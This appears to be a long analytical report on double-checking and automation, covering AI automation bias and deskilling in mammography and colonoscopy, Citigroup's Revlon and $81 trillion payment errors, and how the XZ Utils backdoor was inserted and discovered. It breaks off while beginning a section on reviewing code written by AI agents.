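|---|---|---|
| The machine suggests an answer first | The machine's answer | The doctor may accept the wrong answer |
| The machine marks suspicious spots as the doctor works | The marks, as they appear | The unmarked spot may get less attention |
| The doctor judges, then sees the machine's marks | Nothing from the machine | The doctor has already searched without help |
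| The machine decides which scans get two human readers | Possibly a risk score | The scan may get only one human reader |
| The machine is an extra, separate reader | Nothing from the machine | The human readers still examine the scan |

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that used the last arrangement. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the machine's result. If the machine's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the human readings independent of the machine, but it saves no reading time.

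### Accepting the machine's answer

In 1983, long before today's AI, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions. In later laboratory experiments, volunteers who supervised an automatic system while doing other tasks often overlooked its failures. Researchers call this complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine less closely because it usually works.

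Automation bias includes both following a machine's wrong advice and overlooking what it did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the bias to aviation research. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review that found the bias in experts too, and found that training and instructions had not prevented it.

The best-known test in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

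| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading, so nobody knows how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories.

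In a pilot study published in July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

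The readers' miss rate on the same cancers therefore rose from 29% to 61%. In THERP's terms, this is a dependence of about 45%, similar to that of the paired nurses in the 2026 trial. The estimate is rough because it comes from a few readers and cancers, but it isolates the effect of seeing the machine's answer. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less intently at these images, with fixations lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in misses. Readers may also have seen suspicious areas and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

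False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they read without the tool. The tool marked any spot that scored above 10 out of 100 and showed the score beside the mark, so a low score may have reassured a reader who was already worried about that spot.

False alarms mislead some readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. A false alarm at least gives the reader a marked spot to examine and reject, which a missed cancer does not.

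### A division of labour tested on 106,000 women

In these experiments, researchers chose a high proportion of cases in which the machine was wrong. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in routine screening, where such errors are much less common. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure for the AI group:

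1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on the image until they turned them on at the end of their reading.
4. They were to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
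5. If the software failed to analyse an examination, it got the usual double reading.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. People miss more targets when they expect few, as baggage screeners do. The radiologists still made the final decision, and they recalled only 38.9% of the riskiest group.

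| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They are the trial's main measure of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is below that limit, so the AI arrangement passed. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

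Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% in the other (262 of 355). This comparison is less straightforward because randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings.

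Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been discovered within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those patients were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive tumours, which is somewhat reassuring, but settling the question will require longer follow-up.

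MASAI is still strong evidence that this arrangement can replace routine double reading without a large increase in missed cancers, while cutting radiologists' readings by 44%. It doesn't show how much of the result came from the sorting and how much from the marks. The trial took place in one country with one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method.

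### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

MASAI measured how well radiologists and software worked together, while a study in Poland measured how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI once they were used to having it. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box around anything suspicious on the live video.

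*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers.

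| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is statistically significant, even after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But nobody randomly assigned patients to the "before" and "after" periods, so something else may have changed between them.

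One plausible explanation for the fall in detection is a change in the mix of patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the endoscopists performed as well as before. The records give no reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the researchers could not fully adjust for such a change.

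The results from colonoscopies done with AI add to the doubt. Across all colonoscopies after AI was introduced, with or without it, endoscopists found adenomas in 24.0%, well below the earlier 28.4%. Either the patients changed, or the endoscopists' own detection fell so far that the AI could not make up for it. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The researchers had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so endoscopists may simply have hurried more as clinics got busier.

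A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in endoscopists' unaided detection of polyps after they had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly from before the period to after it.

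Both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The inexperienced ones had been gaining practice for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

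It also matters whether the Polish endoscopists lost skill or just looked less carefully. Practice can restore skill, but these endoscopists were already performing colonoscopies without AI, about 34 each during the three months when their detection appeared to be lower.

If AI does weaken unaided work, many trials may overstate its benefit, because their unaided results come from doctors who also work with it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that comparing days with and without AI makes the software look helpful, with detection rates of 25.3% and 22.4%, even though endoscopists had found more before they started using it. The same concern could apply to MASAI, where the same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose the group. There is no direct evidence that using AI lowered the results of the usual double reading.

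The software's benefit may also vary over the working day. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate was about 40% throughout the day. The study did not randomise the order of patients, but fatigue from repeated alerts is a plausible cause.

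### A model of the human reserve

Gan and Gan used a mathematical model to study how human skill changes when an organisation acts sensibly and its automatic checker improves. They assume that skill fades without practice or training, that both cost money, and that new training takes time to work. The organisation weighs these costs against the full harm from missed errors, so it has no incentive to neglect safety.

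Three sources of evidence add together in the model: what an untrained person could notice (B), trained human skill (K), and the automatic checker (G). If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of correct items, then

share of errors detected = Φ(√(B + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. B is 0.25, and G drops to zero when the checker fails. The table gives the results of the simulation, not measurements from any workplace. Its first row is the weakest checker, and the "first failure" comes after a long spell of normal working.

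| Checker (G) | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (K) | Detection while the checker works | Detection at first failure | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The formula shows why the organisation with the best checker lets its people's skill decline. Keeping skill at 5.12 instead of 0.48 would raise its detection in normal operation only from 99.3% to about 99.9%. With the weakest checker, the same difference in skill would raise detection from about 53% to 86.8%, and the practice would cost the same.

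Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. But during failures it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm an error can do during a failure, and on whether work can stop until the checker works again.

Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. They need to start with a skill level of 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, to have a level of 1 in the fourth period.

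The organisation could instead require its staff to detect at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false-alarm limit from 5% to 20% would lift the worst first-failure figure from 21.5% to 50.6% without requiring more skill from staff.

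The model assumes that people and machine contribute separate evidence, although some tools make expert judgement more valuable, not less. It leaves out automation bias and covers only failures that somebody has recognised. Its main result holds only if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3% or the checker can find at least half the errors without trained help. At MASAI's rate of about 1.5%, the result would depend on the second condition.

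In breast screening, a shortage of readers may be as big a problem as a loss of skill. In MASAI, double reading was a workable fallback because the software failed on fewer than 1% of examinations. If the software stopped altogether, a programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would need about 79% more readings, which its radiologists could not provide quickly even if they had kept all their skill.

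### Rules that require recent practice

In some industries, regulations set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

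An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This keeps pilots in practice at handling that aircraft, but not necessarily at noticing when its automation has gone wrong. In simulator research cited by Gan and Gan, pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

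In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so and had no process to ensure that they stayed proficient. The reactor rules are a better model for medical checkers because they combine a minimum amount of work with a test. The test is needed because an operator can complete every required shift without seeing an emergency, just as a radiologist can read hundreds of mammograms without seeing a cancer that the software has missed.

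### Testing the remedies

Having the doctor judge the scan before seeing the machine's answer is the most direct protection against automation bias, because the answer cannot influence that judgment. Ghanem (2026) makes the same point about people who read a machine's verdict first in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security. In MASAI, doctors judged the image before seeing the machine's marks on it, but they saw the risk score beforehand.

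But a doctor who judges the scan first can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. If a hospital recorded the first judgement and required a reason for changing it, it could at least see how often doctors defer in this way.

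Judging first also can't remove difficulties that the doctor and the machine share, such as a tumour too faint for either to see easily. And it is impractical in colonoscopy, where the software marks the video as the endoscopist watches.

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has also suggested showing users how probable each AI answer is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The Nottingham readers may have used the displayed scores to reject false alarms, but the software gives no score for a cancer it doesn't mark. Teaching alone seems a weak defence, because training and instructions worked poorly in the older research.

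A clinic can easily give its doctors practice without the aid by switching the software off on random days. The Polish results suggest that this may not be enough, because detection fell even though the endoscopists regularly worked without AI. If the cause was reduced attention, they would need feedback on their performance on those days as well as the practice. Doctors may also miss some diagnoses when a helpful tool is off, so practising on test sets of old scans is safer where the sets are realistic enough.

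Regular testing would show whether either remedy works. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the machine on new cases whose correct answers are known, and recording false alarms as well as misses. If people working with the machine do worse than they should with two sets of evidence, they are either deferring to it or using the same clues. For scans, the test should include cancers the software failed to mark, since those caused the large drop in the Nottingham study.

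Such tests need many cases. If an endoscopist's detection rate is measured over only 34 colonoscopies, the true rate could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower, so the test could not reliably detect a six-point fall. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 cases with errors and 100 without are too few to detect the skill lost in one period of their simulation. A hospital would have to combine results from several doctors or compare results over longer intervals. It could then detect a decline across the department before it could tell whose work had changed.

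The software needs testing on the same cases. It may become less accurate without any visible fault, for example when a hospital starts sending it images unlike those it was validated on. A fall in its score would show the hospital that its doctors were relying on a less accurate check than they thought.

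## Bank payments: two Citigroup errors that passed their approvals

Banks also have a second person check payments, a practice called maker-checker control. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, must approve it before the software sends it. For some payments, Citibank, part of Citigroup, adds a third person, the approver, and calls this a "six-eye" procedure. These controls make it harder for one employee to steal and can catch slips such as a mistyped account number. In August 2020 and April 2024, they let through two very large errors, which other checks or other people later found in the bank's records.

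### The Revlon payment of August 2020

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion for seven years from a group of lenders. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, later described what went wrong in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), relying mostly on the trial judge's findings.

On 11 August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares in a newer one. Revlon had to pay those five the interest they were owed to date and, for convenience, decided to pay all the other lenders their interest too, about $7.8 million in total. Nobody was supposed to receive any of the principal, of which about $894 million was outstanding.

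Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff then had to divert the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. If they didn't, Flexcube would wire it to the lenders, because most of the payments it handled went to outsiders.

Under the bank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields: FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. All three people who handled the payment thought PRINCIPAL alone was enough. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

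| Time | What happened | What the person believed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:15–5:45 p.m. | The maker set only the PRINCIPAL field to the wash account | The principal would stay in the bank |
| From 5:45 p.m. | The checker reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was "set to Wash" | The same |
| Next | The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." | The same |
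| Around 6 p.m. | Flexcube warned the checker that funds would leave the bank, and the checker clicked "yes" | The warning referred to the interest |
| 6:53 p.m. | The maker sent the checker screenshots listing both $7.8 million and $894 million as "Amount Paid" | The $894 million had gone to the wash account |

The warning was accurate, but it gave no amount and didn't distinguish interest from principal, so the checker couldn't use it to tell the intended payment from the one Flexcube was about to make.

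### Three approvals based on one belief

If a maker, a checker and an approver all learn a method from the same colleague, they will all be right or all be wrong, and an error will get through as often as if one person did the job alone. Wherever the Citibank team's belief came from, its three approvals worked much like one that day, which is close to what THERP calls complete dependence. The crew of flight 407 compared figures that came from one wrong weight, whereas the Citibank reviewers shared a wrong idea of what a correct entry looked like. They could still have caught a different mistake, such as a wrong account number in the PRINCIPAL field.

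The approver's check was primed, like most of the nurses' double checks, because the checker's email had already given the answer. Comparing the entry with the manual field by field would have shown that two settings were missing.

### How Citibank found the error, and what it took to get the money back

At about 9 a.m. the next day, the checker opened an application that listed "cash breaks", discrepancies between the previous day's credits and debits. The court describes this as part of the checker's normal responsibilities, so it was a structural check. The checker soon saw that the principal had gone to the lenders and emailed the approver at 9:37.

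The person who found the error had therefore approved it the evening before, and still misunderstood the fields. In the email, this person insisted that the principal "was set to wash" and asked whether to report a technical problem. The approver then warned colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly". Staff learned only later in the day that the software had done what they had told it to do. The reconciliation still caught the error because the checker could see that the money was gone without understanding Flexcube.

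Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., nearly five hours after that first email. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten firms, acting for another 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. Citibank had mistakenly repaid in full a loan that had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

Four of those firms had learned of the principal payment before Citibank's notice reached them. An administrator told one of them, HPS, that the repayment was surprising because it didn't appear in Citibank's statement. Someone at another, Allstate, asked colleagues whether it could be a mistake, but later testified that the question was about a mistake in the report of the payment. None of the firms contacted Citibank or Revlon. They had no assigned duty to check the bank's work, and they stood to lose a lot of money by asking.

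In February 2021 the trial court ruled that the ten firms could keep the money. Under New York law, the recipient of a mistaken payment normally has to return it, but some creditors can keep a payment of what a borrower owes them if they had no notice of the mistake. The appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022. It held that the lenders had notice, and that they weren't entitled to repayment at the time because the loan wasn't due until 2023. According to *Down to the Wire*, a note by the law firm Seward & Kissel, the decision narrows the exception to debts that are already payable and recipients with no reason to suspect a mistake.

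### The $81 trillion credit of April 2024

The Financial Times revealed the second error in February 2025, in an article that The Irish Times republished as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). In mid-March 2024, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen.

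The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. (Adding 15 zeros to 280 gives 280 quadrillion, and the article doesn't explain why the total was 81 trillion.) A second person, assigned to check the entry, also missed the error and approved the transaction for processing at the start of the next business day.

This miss is harder to understand than the Revlon one, because anyone could see without a manual that $81 trillion is wrong. Perhaps the unfamiliar screen made the amount hard to read, or perhaps the second person approved it without really looking.

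About 90 minutes after the credit posted, a third employee "detected a problem with the bank's account balances". Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

It is unclear whether the third employee was carrying out an assigned check. Fortune (2025) wrote that this person "came to the rescue", which suggests luck. Citigroup, quoted in CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, said its "detective controls promptly identified the inputting error". This suggests a designed check, because detective controls are procedures for finding errors after they have happened, such as the cash-break review in the Revlon case.

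But Citigroup didn't describe the employee's task in that statement, and a bank under regulators' orders to improve its controls had an interest in crediting those controls. None of the three reports establishes that the employee had a duty to examine those balances, or what prompted them to look, so the classification has to stay open.

Even if the check was assigned, this error was easy to catch because the sum was larger than all of Citigroup's assets (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). Catching it is weak evidence that the same check would catch an extra $81,000.

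### Checking inputs and checking outcomes

Checking an input means comparing what somebody typed with what they should have typed. This can expose a wrong figure, but it relies on the checker knowing what the software will do with the entry. The checker can instead look at the outcome, comparing where the money went with where it should have gone. A balance can reveal a typing slip, a misunderstood field, a faulty manual or a software bug, even if the checker can't tell which it was.

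An outcome check still needs a correct expected outcome to compare against. If Revlon had mistakenly instructed Citibank to repay the principal, comparing the payments with the instruction would not have revealed the mistake.

The other weakness is that nobody can check an outcome until the action has happened. Two more Citigroup errors help show how much this matters. In one, also in April 2024, an employee in the bank's wealth division pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount (Gillespie). In the other, in 2022, a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion (Fortune, 2024).

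| Error | Time before anyone noticed | Where the money or shares were | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment, 2020 | About 15 hours | In the lenders' accounts | Recall notices, a lawsuit and an appeal |
| $81 trillion credit, 2024 | 90 minutes after posting | In Citigroup's own ledger | A reversing entry the same day |
| $6 billion transfer, 2024 | Until the next business day | Inside Citigroup | A correction |
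| Mistyped share sale, 2022 | 15 minutes | Partly sold on the market | A $48 million loss, and $79 million in fines |

The trading error was discovered fastest but still caused a loss, because the bank couldn't take back shares it had sold. The $6 billion transfer went unnoticed for much longer but cost neither the customer nor the bank anything. Whether an error caused a loss depended on Citigroup's ability to undo the transaction by itself.

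More frequent reconciliation would not have been enough to prevent the loss in the Revlon case. An hourly review might have found the error by 7 p.m., but the wires had already gone out by then. The bank would have had to hold the payment until somebody had checked the result, or work out the result before releasing the payment.

BTW Media's analysis of the case favours the second approach. Revlon had supplied only enough cash for the interest, so software could have compared the $7.8 million coming in with the roughly $902 million about to go out. Unlike the approvals, this comparison doesn't depend on anyone understanding the three fields. It would need exceptions for payments the bank intends to make with its own money, and somebody would have to approve those.

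BTW Media considers a limit on size alone a weaker safeguard, because banks that handle corporate loans routinely make very large payments. If staff see a warning for every payment above $500 million, they may learn to click through it. A size limit is well suited to the $81 trillion error, however, because no legitimate payment is anywhere near that large and software can refuse it outright. Citigroup says its preventive controls would have stopped the money from leaving.

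### What the regulators and the bank changed

In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve ordered Citigroup to improve its risk management and controls. The bank also paid a $400 million fine. The orders came weeks after the Revlon payment, as the Los Angeles Times (2020) noted. Portfolio's *Hat év vesszőfutásának vethet véget a Citigroup* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that the payment triggered the proceedings. This may be too strong, since BTW Media points out that the regulators cited long-standing weaknesses across the bank and that no public record shows the payment alone caused the orders.

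Among other things, the OCC told Citibank to reduce manual entry and have its controls independently tested. In 2024 the two regulators fined the bank another $136 million for failing to fix its problems, and the OCC amended its order. It removed the amendment in December 2025 but left the original order in force, according to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*.

Citigroup hopes to have the orders lifted and plans to give regulators an internal audit of its work by the first quarter of 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026). Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, says about 90% of the required work is complete (Bautzer and Anand, in *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis*). In the summer of 2026, internal auditors rejected one version of the evidence that the bank could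 trace aggregated figures to their source, causing a short delay.

Soon after the Revlon error, Citigroup told reporters that it had put "significant, additional controls" in place until its new loan system was running (The National). The bank reports in Citi's *A stronger bank, built to perform* that it has since moved its wholesale lending to that system, Loan IQ. After the 2024 errors, it introduced a companywide tool for vetting large, unusual payments, and a person familiar with the matter told Gillespie that the bank had fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion credit. According to BTW Media, Citigroup's 2025 annual report describes automated controls against large erroneous payments in more than 90 countries.

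These changes address the right weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell how well they work. BTW Media found no public information on whether the automated controls block a payment or only issue a warning, how many errors they have stopped, or whether anyone has re-run the Revlon transaction against them. Automating a process removes the person who forgets to delete the zeros, but also the person who might question a strange amount, so a wrong setting could affect many payments before a reconciliation revealed it.

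According to an internal count that reached the Financial Times, Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. Even if nothing had improved, chance alone would make two successive years differ by at least three well over half the time. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no industry figures for comparison. The count also includes any payment of the wrong amount that the bank eventually recovers, so the Revlon payment, which Citigroup recovered after more than two years, would qualify as a near miss.

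## Software: a backdoor found by chance, and the review of work done by AI agents

Code review is programmers' version of maker-checker control. A second programmer reads each change before it goes into a program and can reject it. In 2024 a trusted member of a small software project got a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, into a component that most Linux systems use. Someone working on an unrelated project found it. Reviewers must now also handle AI agents, which can write changes faster than people can read them and can act on real websites before anyone has checked what they are doing.

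### How the backdoor got into XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Many other programs load its core library, liblzma, to compress or unpack data. A project this small has only one or two maintainers, who accept changes and publish releases. The account that planted the backdoor, named Jia Tan, had contributed to XZ for more than two years. It became a maintainer after other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, was working too slowly.

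People who review an open-source project normally read its repository, the public store that records every change. Most of the malicious code was there, in two compressed files that looked like samples for testing the software. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), looking at the repository revealed nothing wrong.

Maintainers usually publish each release as an archive of source code, and Linux distributions such as Debian build their own packages from it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a build script in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a line that wasn't in XZ's repository. When a distribution built its package, the line unpacked the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma.

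The target was OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with another component that uses liblzma, so someone reviewing OpenSSH would have had little reason to look at XZ. The hidden code took over a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys. Freund hadn't yet worked out what the code did there, but thought it probably let an attacker get in or run commands.

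One designed check did detect a real fault. Version 5.6.0 caused errors in valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults, and crashed in some configurations. The maintainer, who was responsible for explaining the errors but had the most reason to hide their cause, discussed "fixes" on several mailing lists and released 5.6.1, which worked around the errors and adjusted the hidden code.

### Half a second

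Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, later explained that he was running small speed tests, which need an otherwise idle machine, when he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a lot of processor time. He also remembered odd valgrind errors from a few weeks earlier. A login attempt with a made-up user name took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

Freund traced the extra half second to liblzma. At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but then he found the problem in XZ's own releases. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about a month after version 5.6.0 came out. Few distributions had adopted the new versions by then, and most of those that had included them only in pre-release editions.

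Much of the discovery was luck. Freund was using Debian's development edition, which gets new software early, and was doing work in which a small delay mattered. The hidden code was also slow, because it searched through long tables in memory every time OpenSSH started. A faster search might not have caused a noticeable delay. The code also stayed inactive in some conditions an investigator would create, and the delay disappeared when Freund first started OpenSSH by hand.

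Luck mattered less after Freund noticed the delay. Because the code was open, he could compare the archive with the repository and point to the extra line. He wrote that he was not a security researcher, but he knew how to record what the processor was doing and find where a slow run differed from a fast one. He could also report the problem without going through the suspect, first to Debian's security team and then to a list shared by Linux distributions. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect vulnerable systems.

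Freund found the backdoor by chance, since he had no duty to check XZ and no criterion for how long a login should take, though few people could have found it. Open source code, his skill and a place to report made it likely that he would trace a puzzling delay to its cause once he noticed it, but not that anyone would be timing logins that month.

In an earlier case, a user warned Codecov in April 2021 that one of its scripts did not match its checksum, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. Codecov makes software that measures how much of a program its tests cover. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a mismatch means that the file has changed. Anyone could have compared the script with its checksum, but the change was discovered only when a user chose to do so.

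### Which designed checks would have caught it?

The discovery renewed interest in several safeguards, including reproducible builds, which Debian and others had been working on for years. Several people build a program from the same source code and check that they get identical files. If one result differs, somebody may have tampered with that build. The table's last column is inferred from how the XZ backdoor worked, not from a trial of each safeguard.

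| Safeguard | Would it have caught this backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Check the digital signature on the release | No, because the attacker apparently had the signing key |
| Reproducible builds from the release archive | No, because every build would contain the same backdoor |
| Build from the repository instead of the archive | It would have left the hidden code inactive, without revealing it |
| Compare the archive with the repository | Yes, if somebody examined every difference |
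| A second maintainer approves every change to the repository | Probably not, because the test files were unreadable and the extra line was never there |
| A second maintainer approves every release | Only if that person recreated the archive or compared it with the repository |

In a reply to Freund's message, Liguori (2024) wrote that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, and advised against trusting even XZ's older archives. A signature shows who released a file, so it doesn't protect users when that person is the attacker.

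Reproducible builds could have exposed the backdoor if one person had built XZ from the archive and another from the repository, because the two libraries would have differed. If both had used the archive, the libraries would have matched and the check would have missed the backdoor, just as a second nurse or pilot can miss an error by working from the same faulty source. Comparing the archive directly with the repository is simpler, but release archives normally include many automatically generated files that aren't in the repository, so one extra line is easy to overlook among thousands of harmless differences.

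Second-maintainer approval would have been more useful with a specific criterion. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two sample files. A project could require every test file to be used by a test, and contributors to show how they made each file. The second maintainer could then have questioned these files without being able to read them. But the approver also has to be honest and independent, and someone who spent two years building one false identity could have built a second to approve the files.

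The discovery also cast doubt on work that others had already accepted. On the same mailing list, Delalande (2024) hoped that a recent series of Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. A maintainer's good record is a reasonable basis for trust when the main danger is an honest mistake, but it protects much less against someone who built that record to gain trust.

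### Reviewing code that AI agents write

Most errors in AI-written code are accidental, but a reviewer still has some of the same difficulty knowing where to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a typical case in which an agent has finished a change, the tests pass, and a reviewer is looking at a short list of the edits. The reviewer may still not know whether the tests exercised the part that matters, or whether the list shows the riskiest decisions.

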